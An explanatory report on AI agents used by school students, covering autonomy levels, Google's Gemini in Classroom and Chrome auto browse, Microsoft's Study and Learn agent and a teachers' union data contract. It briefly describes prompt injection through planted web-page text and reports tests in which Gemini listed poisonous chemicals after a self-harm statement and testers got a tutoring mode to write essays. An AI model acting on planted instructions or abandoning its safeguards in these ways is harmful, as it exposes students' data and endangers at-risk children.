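# AI agents for school students: autonomy, browsing and data

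## What an AI agent does that a chatbot does not

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task over several steps by using other software. It can open web pages, read files, fill in forms and send messages. It is built around a language model, the same kind of program that writes a chatbot's replies. A chatbot displays the model's output and leaves the user to decide what to do with it, while an agent sends part of the output as commands to other programs, which carry them out.

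Companies market agents mostly to adults at work, but students under 18 can get many of the same products. In *The Agent Problem*, an essay for schoolteachers, Potkalitsky distinguishes agents from chatbots by the data they handle. A chatbot handles the text a student types and the text it sends back. An agent has continuing access to files, email, calendar and browser, and it becomes more useful with each one the student opens to it. Potkalitsky concludes that every gain in capability also exposes more of the student's data. This fits the general-purpose agents he has in mind, but it is a little too strong as a general rule, since an agent that can read only a single folder may do a single job very well.

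A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a web search, a file reader or a program that sends email. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines a tool call as a response that triggers a tool to run. The call names the tool and supplies its arguments, such as the words to search for or the address to write to.

A browser agent works mainly through a web browser. It receives each page as text or as a screenshot, and it clicks, scrolls and types as a person would, often on sites where the user is already logged in. For a student, the most important of these sites is the learning management system, such as Canvas or Google Classroom, where the school posts assignments and students hand them in. The system usually also holds grades, teachers' comments and classmates' names.

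### The loop

A 14-year-old might type "sort out my history assignment due Friday" into an agent that can open the learning management system, read the student's files, search the web and write documents.

The software around the model first combines the student's request, the developer's standing instructions and a description of each tool into an input. The model reads this and produces either a reply or a tool call. The input doesn't identify the assignment, so a sensible first call lists the open assignments for the history class. The software runs the call and adds the result to the input. The result might be an assignment to write a 600-word essay on the causes of the First World War, with two readings attached. The model reads the whole input again, including the result, and calls a tool to open the readings. Later calls might open the student's class notes and search for a source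 that the notes lack. The run ends when the model writes a reply instead of calling a tool. The software can also stop the run earlier if it reaches a step limit or an action that needs approval, or if the student presses stop.

An agent uses the result of each step to choose the next, so an early mistake can affect all the later steps. If the model opens last term's assignment, it will work on the wrong essay, however well it does the later steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) warns that simple errors can compound in this way when no user intervenes. The results also enter the same input as the request, so the model can mistake a sentence planted in a web page for an instruction from the user (prompt injection).

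The student's request is also vague. "Sort out" could mean explain the question, plan the week, write the essay or hand it in. This hardly matters with a chatbot, because the student can ignore a reply that misreads the request, but an agent that misreads it may already have handed in the essay.

### One request at four levels of autonomy

Engineers ranked machines by how much they do without a person long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and the levels of driving automation for cars are a later example. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs the agent to operate without its user. They sort agents into five levels by the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

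For schoolwork, four coarser levels are enough: the system answers only, reads the student's materials, acts with approval, or acts alone.

At the answers-only level, the system has nothing but the sentence the student typed. It can ask which assignment the student means, or give general advice on planning a history essay. The company that runs it receives whatever the student chooses to type or paste, which can include a lot, such as a teacher's comments or a worry about failing the class. Mistakes are limited to the text of the reply. If the reply gets the date of an assassination wrong, the student can check it, and the error reaches the teacher only if the student copies it.

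An agent that can read the student's materials can find the essay question, see that the student has never opened the second reading, and plan three evenings of work. It changes nothing, so a bad plan wastes an evening or so. But it exposes much more data. While working on one assignment, it may go through grades, feedback and a shared document full of classmates' names and drafts. The student did not choose each of these items, and the classmates had no part in the choice. Once the data reach an outside company, the student cannot take them back and has to rely on the company to delete them.

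An agent that **acts with approval** writes a draft into a new document, attaches it to the assignment page, then asks the student whether to hand it in. Besides reading, it can create, change and send things in the student's name. Before the student approves, most of its work is reversible, since the student can delete the draft and many document editors keep earlier versions of a file. After approval, whether the work can be undone depends on the action. Some learning management systems let a student withdraw or replace a submission before the deadline, but an email sent to the teacher can't be taken back.

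Much therefore depends on how well approval works. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at their approver level, since people who approve one action after another stop reading them. They add that an agent may have trouble telling which actions are consequential enough to need approval. School sites have many actions that are easy to misjudge. Clicking "start quiz", for example, looks like opening a page but may use up the student's only attempt.

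When the agent **acts alone**, the student types the sentence and goes to football practice. The system finds the assignment, writes the essay, submits it and perhaps emails the teacher about a missing source. To do this, it needs logins that keep working while the student is away, and it can reach anything those logins open. At the matching level in Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user can watch a log of the agent's activity, and their only control is an emergency off-switch. By the time the student sees the essay, the teacher may have read it, and the school may treat it as cheating. Even if the student withdraws the essay, they have still missed the practice of writing it.

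The same model could run at any of these levels. Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, and that even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every step. They also separate autonomy from agency, which is roughly the range of things a system is able to do. An agent with only a calculator can run unattended, while one with a browser and many other tools may keep stopping to ask. The four levels above mix autonomy and agency, since going from answering to reading adds tools, and going from approval to acting alone removes a person. A school can therefore limit an agent by restricting its tools or by requiring approval. An agent that can only copy deadlines into a calendar could probably act alone without much harm, but one that can send email probably should not, because approval is the only safeguard for email.

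### What the label covers

The word "agent" on a product is weak evidence that it does any of this. Lassiter and Bent find no accepted definition among researchers, who apply the word to systems that call a tool, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and systems that adapt over time. Companies also define it differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use.

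Some products sold as agents only chat. A company can give a chatbot a name and standing instructions, such as to tutor history patiently and never give the answer, and call it an agent, but it is still at the lowest of the four levels. Conversely, a product called an assistant or a chatbot may be able to browse and send email. A parent or teacher learns more from a product's list of tools than from its name, because the list shows what the product can open and what it can change outside its own chat window.

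### Accounts, and how many students use AI

The account an agent runs under also matters. A school or district issues and administers a school account. Its administrators decide which services the student can reach with it, and they can usually switch features off. A student opens a personal account on the company's ordinary consumer terms, and the school does not control it. But if a student installs a browser agent under a personal account and is logged in to the school's site in the same browser, the agent can open whatever the student can open there, even though nobody at the school agreed to it.

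There is no survey figure for how often this happens. The nearest evidence is about which devices children use for AI, and it is only a rough guide because a student can use a personal account on a school laptop. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March. Of those who use AI, 78% use it on their own device and 44% on a school computer or tablet.

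School blocks on AI tools have a limited effect. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) is a survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17. Among those who use AI for schoolwork, 44% had met a block on an AI tool at school, and 59% of that group had switched to a personal device to get round it. This means about a quarter of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork had got round a block this way.

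The same survey has the most recent figure for overall use, with 70% of American teenagers using AI for schoolwork in April and May 2026. *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* (Angelo, 2026) reported that a Pew survey from the previous autumn had put the share at 54%. The gap may be due partly to growth and partly to wording, since the two organisations asked different questions.

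None of these surveys counts agents separately. Pew Research Center (2026) asked teenagers how much of their schoolwork chatbots help with. Common Sense Media's definition of an AI tool includes software that automates tasks, but the types it lists are multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, writing assistants, research tools, image generators, tutors and AI characters. A student whose AI logs in and hands in the work would most likely be counted under "multi-purpose", along with a student who asked one question about 1914. *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) reports on a survey by the nonprofit Britebound that asked what teenagers use AI for. It found that 61% find answers to homework problems and 24% draft papers, but no option covered opening or submitting an assignment. The share of students who use agents is therefore unknown, and the 70% is at best an upper limit on the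 share who use them for schoolwork.

### Three questions, and what changes under 18

How much of this is appropriate for a student depends on the agent's autonomy (what it may do without a person's approval), browsing (where on the web it may go) and data access (what student data it may see, keep and pass on). The same questions apply to an office worker's agent, but some of the answers are different when the user is 14.

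What a student can legally agree to depends on age and place. Minors can generally back out of contracts, but the age for agreeing to the use of personal data online is often lower than 18. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires a parent's consent before a company collects such data from a child under 13. In the European Union, where a company relies on consent, the age is 16, and each country may lower it to as little as 13. A 14-year-old may be able to agree alone in one country but need a parent's consent in another, and a company that has to distinguish these cases needs a way to establish age (age assurance). Potkalitsky asks what happens to terms that a student accepted at 12 once that student turns 18. A 14-year-old can stop an unwanted email by pressing "no" on an approval button, but pressing "yes" does not give a company valid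 permission to process a classmate's draft.

Students also have less choice about their software than adults do. When a teacher sets work inside a product, the student uses it or falls behind, so the school is responsible for where that product can browse and what it collects. Potkalitsky thinks most schools are unprepared, because they wrote their AI policies for chatbots and around who wrote the essay. He suggests deciding what students may use AI for separately from what an agent may access. Whether a student may brainstorm with AI is a teaching question, but different people in the school should decide whether the student may connect an agent to a school email account, because that is a question about data.

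Delegating schoolwork to an agent can also get in the way of learning. An accountant who hands a spreadsheet to an agent wants the spreadsheet, but the history teacher set the essay on the First World War so that the student would write it. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes handing over routine mental work, which can free attention for harder thinking, from "cognitive surrender", in which the AI does the analysis that the student was supposed to learn from. The paper is a review and an argument, with no new measurements, and its distinction is not always easy to apply. Finding the deadline and planning the week look like routine work, but Common Sense Media points out that planning and getting started on hard tasks are skills that teenagers are still developing. Some students, though, may need that help to get to the history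 at all. In the same survey, 44% of teenagers with a formal plan for a disability or learning need had adjusted an AI tool to suit how they learn, compared with 34% of those without one.

Woollaston and colleagues would give much of the control to the teacher, who could change an agent's tools and level of autonomy during a lesson. The agent would also hand over to the teacher at set points. For example, it might fetch the two readings by itself but have to stop for the teacher before writing a paragraph.

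## Google Classroom and Gemini for students of all ages

Google Classroom is the learning management system in Google Workspace for Education, Google's package of email, documents and storage for schools. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) cites Google's count of more than 150 million students and teachers on Classroom. Gemini, Google's AI chatbot, has its own app and is also built into Classroom, the Chrome browser and other products, with different age rules in each. In Classroom, students under 18 get a system that reads assignments and writes study material. Only adults can use the features that act on websites or build AI-powered automations.

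### Two releases, fourteen months apart

From November 2024, school administrators could turn on the Gemini app for students aged 13 and over, according to Google's *Expanding access to the Gemini app for teen students in education* (2024). On 20 June 2025, Google removed the minimum age, as it announced in *The Gemini app is now available to all education users* (2025). Students under 18 got stricter content rules and an introduction to using AI responsibly. The first time a student asked a factual question, the app also checked its answer against Google Search. After that, the student had to press a button to get the check.

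The second step was to extend Gemini in Classroom to students of all ages. Google had already added a Gemini tab for teachers, and later for university students aged 18 and over. It began the wider rollout on the web on 10 August 2026 and on phones a week later, as it had announced on 4 August (Google, 2026).

A 14-year-old with a history essay to write can click a suggested prompt in the tab, then choose the class and the assignment. The software adds the essay's title, the teacher's instructions and the class materials to the prompt. The student can ask for flashcards, a practice quiz or a study guide. If the school has turned on Gemini Notebook, the student can also load the teacher's materials into it and get an audio summary. Google doesn't describe any feature in the tab that hands in work or emails a teacher. The tab therefore belongs at the level of autonomy where a system reads the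 materials a student chooses.

Until August, the Gemini tab in Classroom was on only for students aged 18 and over. Jiang writes this of Gemini as a whole, but it was not true of the app, and Jiang later adds that some younger students already had limited access. The difference matters because the tab appeared only in districts that had already given students the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. Administrators control the tab with a separate setting, which is on by default. A district that had turned on the app and never changed the Classroom setting therefore got the tab without making a new decision. The tab stayed off in districts that had turned the setting off for students.

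An administrator can turn the tab off for everyone with the same setting. To remove it only for under-18s, the administrator puts those students in their own organisational unit, a group of accounts that share settings, and turns the tab off for that unit. The Gemini app has its own control, so it stays available if the district has it on. Tammy Wincup, whose company Securly sells online safety services to schools, told Jiang that administrators end up playing "whack-a-mole" to find out where students can use Gemini.

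The data terms are fairly protective. Google promises that no human reviewer reads chats on school accounts and that it does not use those chats to improve its AI models. Common Sense Media gives the school version its privacy seal in its *Privacy Evaluation for Gemini in Google Workspace for Education*. Mennuti (2026) writes in *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* that only users over 18 can use a newer connection between the Gemini app and Classroom, which draws on grades as well as assignments.

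### Age on a school account

For school accounts, Google relies on an age label that an administrator sets instead of asking students their age. In primary and secondary schools, it treats every account as under 18 unless an administrator has marked it as 18 or over. Universities have the opposite default, so they have to identify students who are under 18.

The default for schools is cautious, giving the restricted version to anyone the district hasn't labelled, even if that means a teacher loses some features. Students can't avoid the restrictions by entering a false birth date. However, the labelling is crude, since a 6-year-old and a 17-year-old get the same label, and the restrictions apply only while the student is signed in to the school account.

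Most of the restrictions don't concern AI. Students under 18 can't upload videos or comment on YouTube, share their location in Google Maps, or buy anything from Google's app store. They can't use Google Pay or Google's cloud computing platform, whatever the administrator chooses. These limits would probably also apply to an agent using a student's account, but only within Google's services.

Under-18s can't use Search Labs, where Google tries out new search features, or the paid Gemini upgrade for schools. They do seem to have gained access to image generation. Google (2025) marked it as 18 and over in a launch guide, but by September 2026 Jiang was reporting that students could generate images through the new tab.

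The most important restriction for agents is on Workspace Studio, a product for building automations, which Google calls flows. A flow can carry out a routine task across several Google services, and adults can include steps in which Gemini summarises or drafts something. Google's help page on age settings seems to contradict itself about whether under-18s can use Studio. Google first says that they can't create a flow with Gemini, add AI-powered steps or see such steps in flows that others share with them. Further down the page, Google lists "Studio" among the services that under-18s can't use at all.

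Google has two products with similar names, Workspace Studio and Studio. Its list of additional services describes Studio as a tool for creative agencies to manage "rich media production". Studio was already on the December 2024 version of the age page, while Google was still rolling out Workspace Studio towards early 2026. The partial limits are therefore the ones that apply to Workspace Studio. Google confirms this in *Allow people to create and use flows*, which says that when a school allows flows, students under 18 can build them by hand from steps that don't use AI.

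Students can therefore still automate tasks, but they must set each step in advance, and no language model chooses the next step. This is ordinary automation, which a student might learn in a computing class. It can still go wrong when nobody is watching, but it isn't vulnerable to prompt injection.

### Auto browse in Chrome

Google's browser agent is auto browse, a feature of Gemini in Chrome. The user opens a side panel and types a task, such as booking a table or comparing prices. Gemini displays a plan, which the user checks before clicking "Start Task". The agent then chooses websites, opens them in a tab and works through the steps. The user can stop it or take over at any time. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that the agent can reach any site the user can, including those where the user is signed in. With permission, it can also use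 Google's password manager to sign in to more sites, without seeing the passwords. It may pass the user's personal information to the sites it visits.

In the terms used earlier, auto browse acts with approval. Google aims for it to ask before sending a message, changing the user's data or submitting a web form, and it may hand control back to the user for steps such as making a payment or accepting terms of service. On a school site, the rule about forms would presumably cover handing in an essay, but it is less clear whether it would cover clicking to start a timed quiz.

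Google calls the agent experimental and warns that it may press the wrong button or buy something without permission, and that prompt injection could lead it to expose private data. Google holds the user responsible for whatever the agent does and calls monitoring the task the most important protection. That is a lot to expect of a 14-year-old who is using the agent to avoid a dull task.

Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* states that "Users under 18 can't use auto browse." The rule covers both personal and school accounts. It is less clear whether adults on school accounts, such as teachers and 18-year-old students, can use the feature. Google Cloud announced in April 2026 that organisations could turn on auto browse for eligible Workspace users, but in May *Gemini in Chrome*, Google's help page for administrators, still stated that accounts managed by an organisation could not use it. Google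 has since extended auto browse to consumers on a cheaper paid plan in the United States and India, according to *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 4 December 2026).

The age rule depends on the age Google has for the account. A student using a family computer where a parent is signed in to an account with a paid plan could probably start a task as the parent.

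Google has prepared three Chrome settings, called policies, that administrators can apply to managed accounts. One controls auto browse in general, and the other two list web addresses where it may or may not act. If Google ever opened the feature to older students, a school could use these lists to allow a library catalogue and block the site that hosts its tests. The lists give schools real control over where auto browse acts, but less control over what it does there. Students read and hand in their assignments on the same site, so a rule based on its address would generally allow both or block both.

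Even without auto browse, Gemini in Chrome can read pages that a user has open. Some under-18s can use it, as shown by Google's help page, which lists functions they can't use, such as the microphone. Parents who supervise a child of 13 or over can turn it off. When a user opens the Gemini panel, Google shares the page in the current tab with Gemini by default, and the user can add up to ten more open tabs. If the current page is a class discussion, Gemini also receives classmates' names and comments. A student who knows about this default can change it in Chrome's settings.

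### What Common Sense Media found

Common Sense Media tested Google's AI twice in 2026, first Gemini on school accounts and then the AI answers in Google Search. Both tests covered the systems' written replies to children, and neither involved an agent acting on a website. They are still relevant to agents, which rely on the same sort of model to interpret what a student wants.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026) rates Gemini on school accounts as high risk overall, though low risk for its use of data. Testers posed as students, sometimes on accounts marked under 18, and had short and long conversations with Gemini. They covered 13 mental health topics as well as homework, sex, drugs and the tools for teachers.

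Gemini gave the same replies to a sixth grader (aged about 11) as to a student in the last year of high school, and wrote on average at an 11th-grade level (aged about 16). It could detect a crisis when a tester described one plainly in a short chat, but it missed signs of psychosis and mania that emerged gradually. In one conversation it replied appropriately to a statement about self-harm, then listed poisonous household chemicals in the next exchange. In another, it identified signs of psychosis but dropped the concern once the tester typed "there's nothing wrong with me."

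Gemini's Guided Learning mode is supposed to lead students through a problem with questions, but testers got it to do homework for them, writing whole essays and filling in uploaded worksheets. Students can also leave the mode at any time.

Schools had little power to change any of this. Administrators could decide who had access and look up transcripts afterwards in Google Vault, an archive tool. But Common Sense Media found no way for them to block subjects such as mental health. Teachers could not read the transcripts unless they were also administrators.

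The assessment illustrates these failures with individual conversations, which show that the failures happen but not how often an ordinary student would encounter them.

Google has since responded to one of the complaints by announcing a control that, according to Mennuti, will let teachers lock students into Guided Learning during class. It requires a paid edition or add-on, and the teacher and every student must have a Chromebook laptop. The lock won't affect homework done outside class, and it can't help much if Guided Learning still writes students' essays for them.

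In the larger July test, Common Sense Media (2026) ran more than 2,600 searches from test accounts for children aged 11 and 15, with SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit content, switched on. The test covered AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, and AI Mode, a separate search tab that works like a chatbot. Common Sense Media rated them an "unacceptable risk", its worst rating.

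AI Mode completed all 180 assignments testers gave it, a mix of maths problem sets and humanities essays. Answers to more than four in ten history questions differed substantially from one search to the next. Grabenstein (2026) reports in *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* that AI Overview missed 29% of explicit statements about suicide and half of the indirect ones.

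Google told Grabenstein that the test used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" and did not reflect how people use Search, and that it could not reproduce or verify many of the responses. The first objection is partly fair for the crisis searches. Testers wrote them to probe for failures, so the 29% miss rate is not a measure of the rate among real children. The objection is much weaker for homework, because students clearly do type assignments into a search box.

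The failure to reproduce the answers is harder to interpret. If the answers vary between searches, Google might well see a good one where a tester saw a bad one. But Common Sense Media also reported that inconsistency as a fault.

The institute within Common Sense Media that ran the July test takes money from the makers of some of the products it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial independence. This funding seems unlikely to have biased the results against Google in particular.

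AI answers in Google Search weaken any school policy that depends on turning Gemini off. According to Common Sense Media, schools have no setting that removes AI Mode, so a student whose district has blocked the Gemini tab can still get a finished essay from the search page on a school laptop. Google points out that parents can block Search and that a "web" filter shows only links. But the filter is in a submenu that the user reaches after the AI answer has already appeared.

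Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at the institute, told Grabenstein that other Gemini products did better than Search at referring children at risk to a trusted adult. He concludes that Search's weaker performance is a design choice and suspects that Google uses a cheaper model there, though he says he doesn't know.

### The argument over the rollout

Torney objects to both the chatbot and the way Google introduced the Classroom tab. In *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, he argues that Google keeps adding features to student accounts and leaves administrators to notice them, which "defaults to adoption, rather than permission." He cites a *New York Times* report in which several administrators said they learned of the change only afterwards. Microsoft, by contrast, supplies its Copilot chatbot to schools switched off for students by default.

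Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, is mainly concerned about how little time schools had to decide. Schools normally vet an online service before students get it, but he told Jiang that this time districts had to decide almost at once whether to block it. He thinks this teaches schools that they must deal with new technology whenever the industry decides.

Google responds that it announced the plan in June and that administrators can turn Gemini off at any time. But most American districts are on summer holiday from June to August, and the post with instructions for administrators came on 4 August, six days before the tab appeared. According to Torney, Google had also said in 2025 that Gemini would be on by default but did not follow through, which probably made it harder for districts to plan.

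The critics are right about the default, though some of the coverage overstates the change. Only students who already had access to the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook got the tab. The change put Gemini beside the assignment, where a student who would never have opened a separate app may well click on it. A district could reasonably want students to have access to Gemini without a tab beside their assignments, but Google assumed by default that it wanted both.

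School principals make a more practical case for access. Michael Martin, principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, told Jiang that nearly all his students can already use Gemini on their phones. "It's not who has AI," he said. "It's who is learning to use AI." This fits the survey finding that many students switch to a personal device when they meet a block at school. Using a school account instead would also put students under Google's school data terms and give administrators a transcript they can check, a benefit Martin doesn't mention.

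Still, his argument supports lessons with a teacher more than a tab that is on by default, and his own school seems to have reached the same conclusion. Martin said Gemini was off at Plymouth because the teachers as a whole had no training in it, yet photographs with the article show a social studies teacher there supervising students' first use of the Gemini app on 28 August. The school was most likely trying it out in one supervised class.

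Shameka Joyner, an elementary school principal in North Carolina, would base students' access to AI on their cognitive ability and academic skills as well as their age. Google's settings partly allow this, because an administrator can put any group of students in a separate unit and turn on Gemini only for them. However, the youngest student in that group would get the same version as a 17-year-old.

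## Microsoft's Study and Learn agent and the teachers' union contracts

Microsoft sells schools a software package much like Google's. The package includes a chatbot called Copilot, where students aged 13 and over can use a tutor called Study and Learn. Microsoft calls the tutor an agent, although it doesn't act outside its own chat. In September 2026, Microsoft signed a contract with American teachers' unions that restricts how its school AI products may use student data and what agents may do for students. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a similar contract in November.

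### What happens in a session

A student with the essay on the First World War might upload the two readings and ask for help understanding them. According to Microsoft's *Study and Learn Agent overview*, the agent starts by asking questions and builds up the subject in steps. It holds back answers and prompts the student to try first. It can also turn the readings into flashcards, matching exercises, fill-in-the-blank sentences and scored quizzes that explain each answer. After a wrong answer, the student can ask for an explanation and try again.

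The agent reads Word documents, PowerPoint slides, PDFs, web pages and Copilot Pages (documents that users create in Copilot). It cites the student's materials so the student can check where a statement came from, and it searches the web for pictures to go with its explanations.

Microsoft says the agent coaches students through writing and won't write their essays. Google's Guided Learning has much the same aim, but Common Sense Media's testers still got it to write whole essays. Microsoft's guides give no figure for how often Study and Learn refuses such requests.

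The activities Microsoft lists do not include sending messages, handing in work or changing anything on another site. The agent therefore belongs at the second of the four levels of autonomy, where a system reads the student's materials. Its design is cautious for that level because the student chooses each file. An instruction planted in a web page would probably result in a bad explanation, since the agent cannot email anybody.

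How much else Copilot can read depends on the version. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat for Students 13+* (jseghersMSFT, 2025), a guide for school administrators, Microsoft explains that the free Copilot Chat can't open the school's emails, documents or meetings. The fuller product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, can open them, and Microsoft made it available to students aged 13 and over at the same time as Copilot Chat. Microsoft warns that Copilot may show users any file they have permission to open, including files shared too widely by mistake. For example, a student who asks an innocent question might get a list of classmates' grades that they would never have found themselves.

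### Turning it on

Unlike Google's Gemini tab, Copilot is off for students aged 13 to 17 until an administrator turns it on. The administrator first registers the institution as a primary or secondary school, then fills in an age field on each student's account.

The field has three values. "Adult" is for people 18 and over, "NotAdult" is for students aged 13 to 17, and "Minor" is for children under 13, whom Microsoft excludes from Copilot. The names are confusing because a 16-year-old is also a minor in the ordinary sense. An administrator who marks every student under 18 as "Minor" will lock them all out of Copilot. That mistake is safer than marking a 12-year-old as "NotAdult", which gives the child access despite Microsoft's age limit.

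Many schools have never used the field. In a comment on Microsoft's guide, one administrator asked whether students whose field was blank would still be blocked. Microsoft now says to check that the field is set to "NotAdult" or "Adult" when someone at a school can't see the agent, so a blank field probably keeps a student out.

The field works much like Google's age label and has the same limits, but it is somewhat more detailed because it separates children under 13 from teenagers.

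Agents have a separate setting from Copilot Chat. Microsoft's guidance for administrators describes Study and Learn as on by default, with nothing to install, but on its troubleshooting page Microsoft tells schools to check that they have enabled agents for students. This most likely means that the agent comes preinstalled and appears once a school has turned on both Copilot Chat and agents.

### What the controls leave open

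In schools, Study and Learn opens in every new Copilot conversation unless an administrator changes the setting. But Microsoft says that "Pre-selected does not mean required." If the school allows ordinary Copilot Chat, a student who tires of Study and Learn's questions can switch to Chat and ask it to write the essay. Study and Learn reopens only when the student starts another conversation.

A school also can't choose to allow only Study and Learn. Microsoft tells administrators to enable agents for students as a whole and then block each unwanted one. Microsoft doesn't automatically block new agents, whether its own or another company's, so administrators have to keep checking for them.

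This is a serious weakness for a school that wants to limit autonomy. The school may have approved a tutor that only reads uploaded files, but a new agent might be able to send messages or open other services, and students could use it until somebody noticed. A list of permitted agents would avoid the problem, because new agents would stay off until the school had reviewed them.

Teachers can't see a student's conversations, quiz results or flashcard progress unless the student shares them. Microsoft designed it this way so that students would practise honestly "without fear of their mistakes affecting their grades." This is a good reason to keep quiz scores private, because a student who expects the teacher to read every wrong answer may well look the answers up first, which would make the quiz useless.

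The objection is that teachers can't tell whether a student is studying if they can't see the chats. The student may have worked through ten hard questions, or switched to ordinary Copilot after the first. Justin Spelhaug, who runs Microsoft's work with schools, told Keierleber in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that AI can hold students back when schools use it casually and without oversight from teachers. Safety is also a concern, because a student may tell a study tool something that an adult ought to know.

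Microsoft partly addresses the safety concern by suggesting that administrators use Purview Communication Compliance, a separate monitoring product, to look for harmful conversations. The school may therefore be able to see chats that the teacher cannot. Schools in England would need to check this closely, because England's product safety standards call for monitoring. A reasonable compromise might be to show teachers which agent a student used and for how long, but keep the answers private.

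### The September agreement

Microsoft, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and the AFT's New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), announced their agreement on 9 September 2026. Formally, the contract is between Microsoft and the National Academy for AI Instruction, which trains teachers to use AI. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the academy came out of the AFT's five-year, $23 million partnership with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The academy, which is responsible for the standard, is therefore a partner of the companies it is supposed to hold to it.

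The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) sets out ten principles. It defines student data to include grades, names, prompts, the AI's replies, location, and anything the product remembers between sessions. Microsoft may not use these data, or teachers' data, to train, test or improve an AI model. The ban applies even if names are removed, covers data Microsoft collected earlier, and continues after the contract ends.

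The one exception is for safety and security. Microsoft may process the minimum data it needs to detect threats such as self-harm, grooming or an attack on its systems, and may use that data to improve a particular safety filter but not a general model. If the academy asks, a senior Microsoft officer must confirm in writing each year that the company has complied.

Microsoft also may not sell the data or use them for advertising or product development. The district decides how long to keep the data, and once it asks for deletion, Microsoft has up to 180 days to remove them from active systems. If a product has a memory feature that saves information about a student, the student must be able to see that information, erase it and turn the feature off.

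The contract forbids keystroke logging, long-term profiles, biometric data and continuous monitoring of attention unless the district agrees in writing. The AFT's claim in its press release that students "can never be tracked" goes further than the contract, since a district can approve tracking. Microsoft also obtained an exemption from these prohibitions for two products that coach students in public speaking.

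The most contested term concerns telemetry, which is technical data about how people use a product, with identifying details removed. Microsoft may use it for "product improvements", but not to train generative models or build profiles of students. Sparks points out that removing identifying details doesn't always work. A student's essay might mention a family quarrel on holiday in Maine, and a teacher's request for help with a letter might mention the same holiday and a divorce. Someone who combined the two could work out who the child was.

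That example concerns the text of essays and prompts, which the contract treats as student data. The contract also counts data as telemetry only if nobody could reasonably link them to a student or teacher, so data that failed this test would keep the stronger protection. But Microsoft makes the first judgment about which data pass, and a district would have trouble checking it.

Other terms ban AI companions that simulate friendship and require Microsoft to report data breaches to the district within 72 hours. Microsoft must pay for an independent study of how well its products serve different groups of students. It also had 90 days to produce a plain-language guide for families, and published one on 2 December, a few days before the deadline.

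The contracts are not always carefully drafted. Sparks describes the duty to report breaches as permanent, but under one clause it lasts as long as Microsoft holds the data, and under another it ends after two years at most.

### Who adopts it and who can enforce it

The contract protects a district's students only once that district adopts it. Fortune (2026) reports that the standard becomes legally enforceable when it is written into a district's own Microsoft agreement, and that it doesn't ban AI in classrooms. Merod (2026) reports in *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft* that since 1 November, any American district has been able to add the terms without renegotiating or renewing its contract. The country has roughly 13,000 districts, and Spelhaug told Keierleber that about two dozen had expressed interest.

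If Microsoft commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, a district that has adopted the terms can end the agreement and seek whatever damages its contract or the law allows. After giving Microsoft time to correct a breach, the academy or the AFT can also withdraw the company's right to say it meets the standard, and can announce the withdrawal publicly. Either can go to court immediately to stop continuing harm.

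The contract specifies no remedy for parents or students. A parent who believes Microsoft has misused a child's data would have to persuade the district or the union to act, or rely on existing privacy law, which the contract supplements.

The agreement runs for two years unless both sides renew it, and Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice. The bans on training and selling remain in force after it ends, but a district that wants the other protections to last would be wise to write them into its own contract for a fixed period.

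### The clause on agents

The agreement covers agentic features, which it defines as those that can "initiate, approve, transmit, modify, or execute actions on behalf of a user". Its examples include sending messages, submitting work, changing settings and buying things. Schools must be able to turn all of these off for students.

A stricter rule applies to actions with consequences outside the company's own systems. These must be off by default for students until an authorised administrator turns them on. The school must approve them explicitly and limit their permissions. They also require "appropriate human oversight" and a complete log of what the agent did.

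This is close to what a cautious school would want, and it leaves the decision to the school instead of a 14-year-old. If a Microsoft agent could hand in the history essay on Canvas, which another company runs, that ability would be off unless the district turned it on. But Microsoft also makes Teams, where many schools set and collect assignments. An agent handing in the essay there might be working only within Microsoft's systems, so the default might not apply. The clause also requires the school's approval for "any such capability", which could cover Teams as well, so the wording supports either reading.

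The contract also doesn't define appropriate oversight, which could mean that a teacher approves each submission, that the student presses "yes", or that somebody reads the log the following week. The academy's form for its own use of AI products prohibits "autonomous action-taking without approval", but it doesn't bind school districts.

A larger gap comes from how the agreement defines the products it covers. It applies to AI products "primarily designed and marketed" for students, teachers and administrators, and excludes general-purpose software for work, communication and search, even when schools license it. Study and Learn, a tutor that takes no outside actions, is clearly covered. Ordinary Copilot Chat, which offices also use, may not be, and Microsoft lets students switch to it from Study and Learn. A general browser agent would most likely be excluded. The clause on agents may therefore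 not apply to the products that are more likely to take outside actions. A district adopting the standard should ask Microsoft to name the covered products in writing.

In the products the contract covers, Microsoft can't activate new agentic actions without telling the district and letting it manage the settings. A school can also switch off an agent's access to another company's systems, but the contract sets no rule about which websites the agent may visit once that access is on.

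### Anthropic's agreement

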